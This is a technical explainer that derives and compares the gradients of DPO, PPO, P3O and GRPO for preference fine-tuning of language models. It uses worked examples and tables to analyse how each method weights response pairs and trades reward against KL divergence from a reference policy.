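# How DPO's gradient differs from a policy-gradient update, and what this means for the trade-off between reward and KL divergence

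## What are DPO, the policy gradient and the trade-off between reward and KL divergence?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and policy-gradient methods are two ways of fine-tuning a language model to give responses people prefer. Both start from a model that already answers prompts reasonably well and aim to improve its answers without moving it far from where it started. Policy-gradient methods, the best known of which is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), generate responses, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO trains directly on pairs of responses in which one was preferred, much like training a classifier.

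### The policy, the reward model and the objective

Researchers treat a language model as a policy, π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, for measuring how far training has moved the policy.

Human comparisons supply the signal about quality. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. To turn these choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their rewards:

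$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward margin of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a margin of 3 gives it a 95% chance. A reward model is a network that developers fit to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood under this formula. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

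Simply maximising the reward would be a mistake, for reasons given below, so the standard objective subtracts a charge for drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the same objective as the earlier reinforcement-learning work:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

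with an average over prompts on top. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and here it covers the whole response, which makes it a sum over the response's tokens. The coefficient β sets the price of one nat in units of reward.

The main reason for the KL penalty is that a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. According to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), if β is too small, the model can overfit the reward and lose coherence or stray off topic. If β is too large, the model stays close to its starting point and training achieves little. The penalty also helps when several responses tie for the highest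 reward. Every distribution over those responses has the same expected reward, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the KL term singles out one of these distributions as the best.

### The policy gradient and what PPO adds

How can a computer improve an average over responses when text is discrete and one cannot differentiate through the act of sampling a word? The policy gradient gets around this with an exact identity:

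$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make response y more likely, and the reward weights that direction. In practice, one samples a batch of responses, scores them and averages the weighted gradients.

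The raw gradient estimate is noisy. A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the reward, typically an estimate of the average reward for that prompt, so that a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds the baseline. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the policy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, A. PPO learns its baseline with a value function, a network trained to predict future reward.

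Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch instead of discarding it after one. After the first step, though, the samples come from a slightly outdated model, the previous policy π_old. PPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio ρ = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x), and it limits how far the ratio can profitably move by clipping it:

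$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big]$$

With ε = 0.2, a response stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely than it was under the previous policy if its advantage is positive, or 20% less likely if its advantage is negative. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

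For language models there is one more piece. Developers place the KL penalty inside the reward, so that PPO maximises

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average of this modified reward under π is J. The modified reward's second term depends on the parameters, but the extra gradient from this dependence averages to zero, by the same argument as for the baseline. The policy gradient with the modified reward is therefore the gradient of J.

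The formulas above treat a whole response as one action, but PPO implementations work token by token. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's single score goes to the last token, each token gets its own share of the KL penalty, and a further procedure spreads the credit back over the earlier tokens.

### Deriving DPO in four steps

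DPO comes from the same J by a different route, which starts by asking which policy would maximise J if one could choose any distribution at all. The answer has a closed form, the target policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. The proof is short, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a version of it. Substituting the definition of π* into J and collecting terms yields, for each prompt,

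$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximiser.

A toy example shows how β affects the target policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy produces the good one 10% of the time. The target policy produces the good one 23% of the time when β = 1 and 99.96% of the time when β = 0.1.

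For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. The second step is to turn the formula around and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The third step is to insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The probability of a human choice then depends only on π* and π_ref, which are ordinary language-model probabilities.

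The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. Writing y_w for the response that won and y_l for the one that lost, this gives a logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

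This is the loss used to train a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat that quantity as an implicit reward, defined by how the policy differs from the reference. The implicit margin is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses of a pair. DPO needs no separate reward model or value function, and in its original form it needs no sampling during training.

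The derivation gives the policy that DPO should reach if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data cover enough responses and the network is flexible enough. It does not determine how reward and KL divergence change during training.

Offline DPO, the original form, uses a fixed dataset of pairs that people labelled before training began. With a reward model, one can also run DPO online. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, and the reward model assigns them rewards r₁ and r₂. They label the first response the winner with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), following the Bradley-Terry formula, and apply the same loss. This win-or-lose label is called a hard label. One can instead put the probability itself into the loss as a soft label, which removes the randomness of drawing a winner. Online DPO is the natural version to compare with PPO,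 because both then learn from fresh samples and the same reward model.

### The reward-KL frontier

It is fairer to compare two methods by the reward each obtains at a given KL divergence than by reward alone, which would favour whichever method drifted further from the reference policy. The reward-KL frontier is the highest expected reward that any policy can attain at each KL divergence from the reference policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that for any limit on KL divergence, the best policy is unique and has the same exponential form as π* above. The target policies for different values of β therefore trace out the frontier, from the reference policy (very large β) towards a policy that produces only the highest-reward responses (β near zero). The paper also shows that any policy that stays within the limit and comes close to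 the best attainable reward must be close to the best policy as a distribution.

The frontier is concave, meaning that each additional nat of KL divergence adds less reward than the one before. If a coin flip decides which of two policies on the frontier answers each prompt, the expected reward of this mixture is halfway between theirs, because expected reward is linear in the policy. Its KL divergence is at most halfway between theirs, because KL divergence is convex. The mixture therefore lies on or above the straight line between the two points, and the frontier is at least as high as the mixture. The same holds for a biased coin.

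In the toy case, raising the share of good responses from 10% to 30% adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. The next three increases of 20 percentage points add 0.36, 0.52 and 0.73 nats. The slope of the frontier at the point for a given β is β, because J is at its maximum where a small increase in KL divergence adds as much reward as penalty.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the largest gain in reward over the reference policy at a given KL divergence. The gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences between π* and π_ref in both directions, and they can estimate it from samples of the reference policy alone. On a safety task and a summarisation task, they found that PPO fell well below this limit, while drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to it.

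In the experimental papers, "frontier" usually means something weaker than the best attainable trade-off. Rafailov et al. and Wu et al. both save copies of the model at intervals during training and plot each copy's reward against its KL divergence. Each curve shows what one method achieved with one set of training choices. When DPO's curve lies below PPO's, PPO achieved more reward at the same KL divergence in that experiment, but it may still be some way from the best attainable trade-off.

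### Two KL divergences that are easy to confuse

The KL divergence in J compares the current policy with a fixed reference policy, so it accumulates over the whole of training. β sets how much J falls for each unit of divergence.

PPO also tries to limit how far each update moves the model from the previous policy, which generated the current batch. Schulman and colleagues tested a version of PPO that penalises the KL divergence between the two, doubling the penalty coefficient when the divergence exceeds its target by more than half and halving it when the divergence falls well below the target. They also call this coefficient β, but it is not the β in J. They found that clipping, which limits the update without computing a divergence, worked better. For language models, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions a similar automatic adjustment of the β in J, which holds the divergence from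 the reference policy near a chosen value.

Controlling one of these divergences does not control the other. For small moves, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of a single step. A PPO run with tight clipping and no penalty in the reward can therefore move very far from the reference policy through many small updates. DPO's loss includes the reference policy but not the previous policy, so the size of each step depends on the learning rate and other optimiser settings.

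### The claim by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley reported in October 2023 that PPO and DPO trade reward against KL divergence differently, although both derive from the same J. Their paper proposes a third method, Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which applies the policy gradient to pairs of responses, and section 4.3 compares it with the other two. The passage on DPO makes a three-part claim.

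DPO's gradient points in a similar direction to the pairwise policy gradient, since both raise the log-probability of one response relative to the other, but DPO multiplies by a different weight. Comparing the two formulas algebraically is enough to check this.

The second is an observation from their experiments that online DPO usually reached a higher reward than PPO but controlled the KL divergence less well. A few months earlier, Rafailov and colleagues had reported a better trade-off for DPO than for PPO. In their sentiment task, DPO trained on a fixed dataset reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence.

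The third part is an explanation, which Wu and colleagues introduce with the words "We hypothesize". They suggest that DPO pulls the policy towards the target policy without considering the reward directly, using an alternative "distance" that they do not define. As a result, they say, "the intermediary steps are not guaranteed to maximize the KL-Reward trade-off". PPO and P3O, by contrast, are supposed to rest on the idea that every gradient update strictly improves the policy. The ablation experiments vary P3O's clipping and KL coefficient, but not DPO's weight.

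## How does each method weight a pair of responses?

A policy gradient scores one response at a time while DPO compares two, so their updates are hard to compare directly. Wu and colleagues rewrite the policy gradient as an average over pairs of responses. In that form, both methods multiply the same vector by a number, the pair weight, which determines how much each pair changes the model and at what point it stops changing it. For fresh samples and before any clipping, the methods differ only in this weight.

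### The policy gradient over pairs

Fix a prompt x, leave out the KL penalty for now, and write g(y) for the gradient ∇_θ log π(y | x). The derivation begins by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Wu and colleagues choose r̄, the average reward of the current policy on this prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi}\big[(r(y_1)-\bar r)\,g(y_1)\big]$$

Since r̄ is itself an average over responses, one can replace it with the reward of a second, independent response y₂ from the same policy:

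$$=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,g(y_1)\big]$$

Nothing distinguishes y₁ from y₂, so swapping their names gives an equally valid formula, with (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) g(y₂) inside the average. The mean of the two formulas is the pairwise policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\,(g(y_1)-g(y_2))\big]$$

A step along g(y₁) − g(y₂) raises the log-probability of the first response relative to the second. The coefficient on this vector is the reward margin, so the update favours the response with the higher reward in proportion to the margin, and pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing.

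The formula gives the correct gradient in the toy example from the previous section. If the model gives the good response 10% of the time, 18% of pairs are mixed, with one good and one bad response. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of a good response. The vector for a mixed pair then has length 1, so the formula gives half of 0.18, or 0.09. Differentiating the expected reward directly also gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

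If the responses come from the previous policy π_old, each pair needs a correction factor ρ₁ρ₂, the product of the two responses' probability ratios π/π_old. Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues gives the formula with this factor. Xu and colleagues outlined a similar gradient for ranking problems in 2020, and P3O adds clipping and KL control to it.

In P3O, the model generates two responses to each prompt, the reward model scores both, and the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty from each score before taking clipped gradient steps on the pairs. One version clips the probability ratio of each response separately, much as PPO does. The other, joint clipping, limits how far log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) can move from its value under the previous policy. On a summarisation task, separate clipping reached a slightly higher reward, but joint clipping gave the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. P3O needs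 no value function because the second response supplies the baseline, which is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average reward.

### Putting the KL penalty back

When Wu and colleagues set their gradient beside DPO's, they print it with the plain reward, although P3O trains on the penalised reward. This makes the methods look further apart than they are. Restoring the penalty takes one substitution, which their paper doesn't carry out. Two abbreviations help, Δ_r for the reward margin and Δ_π for the implicit margin:

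$$\Delta_r=r(y_1)-r(y_2),\qquad \Delta_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

The penalised reward of a response is its reward minus β log(π/π_ref), so the difference in penalised reward between the two responses is Δ_r − Δ_π. The gradient of the regularised objective is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[(\Delta_r-\Delta_\pi)\,(g(y_1)-g(y_2))\big]$$

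The KL penalty thus enters the policy gradient as the implicit margin Δ_π, the same quantity that DPO trains. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so Δ_π is zero for every pair and the full reward margin drives the update. As the policy learns to favour the better response, Δ_π grows and the push towards that response weakens. The push reaches zero when Δ_π equals the reward margin and reverses if Δ_π exceeds it.

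### The DPO gradient

For DPO, take the first response as the winner. The loss on the pair is −log σ(Δ_π), and the derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of Δ_π is β(g(y₁) − g(y₂)). By the chain rule, a gradient-descent step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)\,\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$$

This is the same vector as before. Rafailov and colleagues read the weight as a measure of how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. It is β/2 at the start of training, approaches β when the policy strongly favours the loser, and fades towards zero when it strongly favours the winner. (Their appendix prints the weight with winner and loser swapped, while the main text has it right. Wu and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ that doesn't follow from their loss.)

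This weight doesn't depend on the size of the reward margin. With hard labels, the reward affects a DPO update only by determining which response is labeled the winner. At the first step, pairs with reward margins of 0.1 and 4 get the same weight, and they differ only in how often the higher-reward response wins.

Soft labels bring the margin into the formula. The first response wins with probability σ(Δ_r), so the loss on the pair becomes

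$$-\sigma(\Delta_r)\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi)-\sigma(-\Delta_r)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)$$

Its derivative with respect to Δ_π simplifies to σ(Δ_π) − σ(Δ_r), and the descent step is

$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(\Delta_r)-\sigma(\Delta_\pi)\big)\,\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$$

The soft-label step also equals the average hard-label step when the winner is sampled with probability σ(Δ_r).

### The two weights side by side

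The following comparison is calculated directly from these formulas and is not a result in either paper. The policy gradient weights a pair by ½(Δ_r − Δ_π), and soft-label DPO weights it by β(σ(Δ_r) − σ(Δ_π)).

Because σ is an increasing function, the two weights always have the same sign. Whenever the policy gradient would raise the first response relative to the second, so would soft-label DPO. Both weights are zero for every pair if and only if the implicit margin equals the reward margin everywhere, which is true only of the target policy. (Agreement on each pair doesn't mean that the averaged updates point in the same direction, since all pairs act on the same parameters with different relative weights.)

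When the margins are small, the two methods' weights are also nearly proportional. Near zero, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4, so the DPO weight is about β(Δ_r − Δ_π)/4, which is β/2 times the policy-gradient weight. With fresh samples from the current policy, the expected DPO step is then about β/2 times the gradient of J. This constant factor only rescales the learning rate, so online DPO with small margins closely approximates a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty.

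The equivalence requires fresh samples. Wu and colleagues store the generated pairs in a replay buffer and apply the DPO loss without correcting for the samples' age, so the equivalence weakens as the buffer ages. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. If the reference policy generated them and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the expected first step is the same as in online DPO. After that step, the pairs no longer come from the current policy.

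At larger margins the weights separate even on fresh samples. The table leaves out the constant factors ½ and β:

| Reward margin | Implicit margin | Policy gradient | DPO, soft label | DPO, hard label (first response wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.482 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | −0.016 | 0.0025 |

From the first row to the second, the reward margin rises from 1 to 4. The policy-gradient weight quadruples, while the soft-label DPO weight only about doubles. With an implicit margin of zero, the DPO weight can't exceed 0.5, and it is already close to that at a reward margin of 4. DPO therefore gives nearly the same weight to pairs with large and very large reward margins.

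This flatness may be reasonable. A reward margin of 4 corresponds to a 98.2% chance of winning and a margin of 8 to a 99.97% chance. A reward model trained on a limited number of human choices has little basis for distinguishing the two, yet the policy gradient gives the second pair twice the weight. If large margins are mostly artefacts of the reward model, DPO loses little by ignoring their size. But an experiment that measures success with that same reward model treats large margins as real, so the flatness can only hurt DPO's results there.

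In the last row, the policy has overshot and favours the better response by more than the reward justifies. The policy gradient corrects this with a weight of −2, equal in size to its weight in the third row, where the policy was 2 short of the target. DPO corrects it with a weight of −0.016, less than a sixth the size of its third-row weight of 0.101. An excess of 2 in the implicit margin can mean a large change in probability. With β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the log-odds between the two responses are 20 nats past the target.

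The correction is weak only for pairs with a clear winner. If two responses are equally good but the implicit margin is 2, the soft-label weight is −0.381, about 25 times the weight in the last row, where the overshoot is the same size.

Hard labels also make the correction erratic. In the last row, the better response wins the draw 98.2% of the time, and each of these draws has a weight of 0.0025, which pushes the policy further out. The worse response wins the other 1.8% of draws, which have a weight of −0.9975 and pull the policy back. The average weight is −0.016, so the correction comes entirely from the rare draws that the worse response wins. A batch of 100 such pairs has about a one-in-six chance of containing none of these draws, in which case every pair pushes the policy outward. If a developer skips the draw and always labels the higher-reward response as the winner, DPO never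 pulls the policy back on these pairs.

### A squared loss gives the policy-gradient weight

Is the difference due to DPO's use of pairs, to the implicit reward or to the logistic loss? One can find out by keeping the first two and changing the third. Suppose the loss on a pair is half the squared difference between the margins:

$$\ell=\tfrac12\,(\Delta_r-\Delta_\pi)^2$$

Differentiating with the two responses held fixed gives a descent step of

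$$\beta\,(\Delta_r-\Delta_\pi)\,\big(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\big)$$

Averaged over fresh pairs from the current policy, this is exactly 2β times the gradient of J, at every margin. The difference between online DPO and the policy gradient therefore comes from the logistic loss. Near zero, the logistic loss has the same shape as a quarter of the squared loss, which explains the factor of β/2 found above.

This variant needs a numerical reward for each response, so it suits online training with a reward model better than a dataset of human choices, which records only which response was preferred. Like the policy gradient, it is vulnerable to exaggerated reward margins. On stale or fixed pairs, the weight is still Δ_r − Δ_π, but the average is over responses that the current policy may no longer produce, so the step is no longer a multiple of the gradient of J.

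### What happens without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues tested the update without DPO's weight, using a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. With equal emphasis on both, this is the DPO update with a constant weight. They used it for generating film reviews with positive sentiment, where they tried coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on the loser's term. They dropped it for summarisation and dialogue because its output was generally meaningless. Both summaries they print consist mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

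They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of the losing response's likelihood. A log-probability has no lower bound, so a constant weight keeps pushing the model to make losing responses less likely, long after the pair is in the right order. DPO's weight shrinks as the implicit margin grows. The comparison supports using a weight that shrinks, but it doesn't show that the logistic weight is better than the policy gradient's Δ_r − Δ_π, which also shrinks and then changes sign.

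Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, studied the weight during training. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with offline DPO and with PPO, and tested whether the gradient at each stage made the finished model's answers more likely. To isolate the effect of DPO's weight, they split the training pairs into thirds by weight and measured each third separately.

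They concluded that DPO's weight acts as a regulariser against overfitting by reducing the influence of pairs the model has already learned, but provides no useful reward signal. This fits the algebra, since the hard-label weight depends only on the implicit margin. For PPO, they treated the absolute size of each token's advantage as the weight and found that it did carry information about how different groups of tokens affect learning. They measured progress towards the model's final answers rather than reward or KL divergence, so their results are evidence about what the weight responds to, but don't show whether DPO's trade-off is worse.

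### Adding a constant to the rewards of a prompt

Both pair weights depend on the reward only through the margin Δ_r, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a per-prompt constant. Their Theorem 2 shows that, given the same prompts and responses, replacing a reward function with an equivalent one doesn't change the P3O or DPO update but can change the PPO update.

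The property matters because human comparisons can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't affect the target policy either. A reward model can therefore give high scores to all responses to one prompt and low scores to all responses to another without fitting the data any worse.

PPO's learned value function breaks the invariance. Suppose two responses have rewards of −1 and 1, and the value function correctly predicts their average of 0. If 10 is added to both rewards, the advantages should stay at −1 and 1, but they are 9 and 11 while the value function still predicts 0. PPO's update then pushes up the probability of both responses, including the worse one. In the token-by-token version, earlier tokens also get a share of the extra 10 points.

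Theorem 2 assumes that the value function starts out the same under both rewards. It proves that PPO's updates differ, which is weaker than proving that PPO ends up with a worse policy. The offset doesn't change the exact policy gradient for whole responses, because it acts like any other baseline. It mainly adds noise to each batch until the value function adjusts to the offset.

Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from the target policy. They interpret β log Z(x) as a value function for the reference policy and argue that the policy gradient could have high variance without it. A learned value function can replace it but may be hard to train. They note that earlier work instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt. DPO doesn't need a baseline because β log Z(x) cancels within each pair.

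DPO and P3O do depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles Δ_r and changes both methods' updates. It also changes the target policy in the same way as halving β.

### GRPO and DPO

Recent papers connect policy gradients to DPO through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. To compute each response's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from that response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Developers often use GRPO on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

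*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the P3O team) argues that GRPO "is secretly DPO". It shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's gradient compares the correct responses in a group with the incorrect ones, so a group that is all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing. The paper then reduces the group to two responses. If only one is correct, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. This version kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 while generating 12.5% as many responses and taking 21% of the training time.

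Part of their explanation for why so few responses suffice is that two responses from the same model to the same prompt tend to have correlated gradients, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the shared noise. With the best coefficient on the subtracted gradient, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ here is the correlation between the two gradients. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance. The argument applies to any method that uses g(y₁) − g(y₂), however it weights that difference.

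*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for binary rewards and without clipping, GRPO and DPO average over the same vectors and differ "only by positive weighting". In its proof, if a share p of a group's responses is correct, the GRPO gradient is √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) bases a training method on the same idea. It applies the contrast between good and bad responses used in DPO-like methods to responses that the model generates during training and a checker marks.

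These results establish a shared vector, but the weights still differ. With binary rewards and two responses, GRPO gives every mixed pair a weight of 1, which is the pair's reward margin. Wu, Ma and colleagues calculate that a response's advantage then equals, on average, its reward minus p, where p is now the model's chance of answering correctly. This gives the policy gradient with the ideal baseline. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 3.3 for one it gets right 10% of the time. GRPO usually also averages over the tokens of each response, so its vector matches DPO's only up to a correction for length.

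With real-valued rewards, two-response GRPO weights pairs differently from both methods. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the reward margin is 0.1 or 4. Soft-label DPO at the start of training would give these pairs weights of 0.025 and 0.482. Two-response GRPO is even less sensitive to the size of the reward margin than DPO, and it amplifies trivial differences.

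The KL penalty matters a good deal for the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, although Wu, Ma and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because they say it doesn't change the core of the optimisation. Including the penalty in the reward of a pairwise policy gradient gives a mixed pair a weight of 1 − Δ_π, which turns negative once the implicit margin exceeds 1. The DPO weight, with the correct response always labelled the winner, is σ(−Δ_π), which is never negative. Beyond that margin, the penalised policy gradient pulls the correct response back towards its reference probability while DPO keeps raising it relative to the incorrect one, so one update is no longer a positive multiple of the other.

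## What "distance" to the target policy does each method reduce?

The DPO loss gives an exact meaning to the "distance" that Wu and colleagues leave undefined. For each pair of responses, it measures how far the policy's implied preference probability is from the true one, and averages this over the pairs in the data. A policy gradient on J reduces another distance to the target policy, KL(π || π*). Under suitable conditions, both distances are zero only at the target, but they can rank other policies differently.

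### The policy gradient reduces the reverse KL divergence

The derivation of the target policy has already linked J to this divergence. Writing the reward as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z makes the reference policy cancel from J, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The gradient of J is therefore −β times the gradient of KL(π || π*). With β = 0.1, a step that raises J by 0.01 lowers this divergence by 0.1 nats. The identity holds for every policy, even when the model can't represent π*. Rafailov and colleagues also start from the divergence and derive the objective that PPO maximises.

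Raising J is the same as moving the policy closer to the target in this divergence. This weakens one part of Wu and colleagues' explanation, which contrasts DPO, which aligns the policy with a target, with methods that consider the reward directly. The contrast has to lie in the kind of distance each method reduces.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so it gives two measures of distance between the policy π and the target π*. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π || π*), averages over the policy's responses and is large when the policy produces responses that are very unlikely under the target. The forward KL divergence, KL(π* || π), averages over the target's responses and is large when the policy rarely produces responses that the target produces often. Both differ from the KL divergence that J penalizes, which is measured from the reference policy.

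### DPO reduces a divergence between coin flips

For a pair of responses, let p = σ(Δ_r) be the true probability that the first one wins and q = σ(Δ_π) the probability that the policy implies. One can think of these as the biases of two coins. Averaged over the random label, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)=H(p)+\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

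The entropy H(p) comes from the randomness of the preference, and no policy can reduce it. The excess loss is the KL divergence between the two coin flips, so the expected DPO loss is the average of kl(p || q) over the pairs in the data, plus a constant. The target policy's implicit margin equals the reward margin on every pair, so p is also the preference that the target policy implies, and the DPO loss compares π with π* two responses at a time.

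The result depends on which pairs appear in the data. Pairs that occur often count for more, and a response that never occurs has no direct effect on the loss. The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses in each pair. If a policy halves the probability of both responses and moves the freed probability to a third response outside the data, the loss doesn't change.

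However, the data doesn't have to include every possible pair. If any two responses can be linked by a chain of compared pairs, matching the preference on each compared pair fixes all the probability ratios, so π* is the only policy with zero excess loss. Rafailov and colleagues also assume the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, since otherwise the log-ratio is undefined.

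If the labels always mark the higher-reward response as the winner, instead of doing so with probability p, the true preference probability is effectively 1, so the loss keeps falling as the implicit margin grows without limit.

In online DPO the pairs come from the current policy, so the distribution of pairs being averaged over changes during training. Each update ignores the policy's effect on which pairs will be sampled next. Online DPO therefore reduces the coin-flip divergence on each new batch, but it doesn't descend a single fixed function.

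### A worked case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 2 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. The target policy is (0.881, 0.119). For a policy at (0.7, 0.3), the reverse KL divergence is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.881}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.119}\approx 0.116$$

The policy's implicit margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, which implies a preference of q = 0.7, while the true preference is p = 0.881. The DPO loss on a pair of distinct responses is 0.458, of which 0.365 is entropy. The excess is 0.092, exactly the forward KL divergence KL(π* || π). (A pair containing the same response twice has no excess loss.)

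The match with the forward KL divergence is special to this case. The following rows keep the policy and the target the same but change β, with the rewards scaled to match:

| β | Rewards | Reverse KL | Forward KL | DPO's excess loss per distinct pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.002 |

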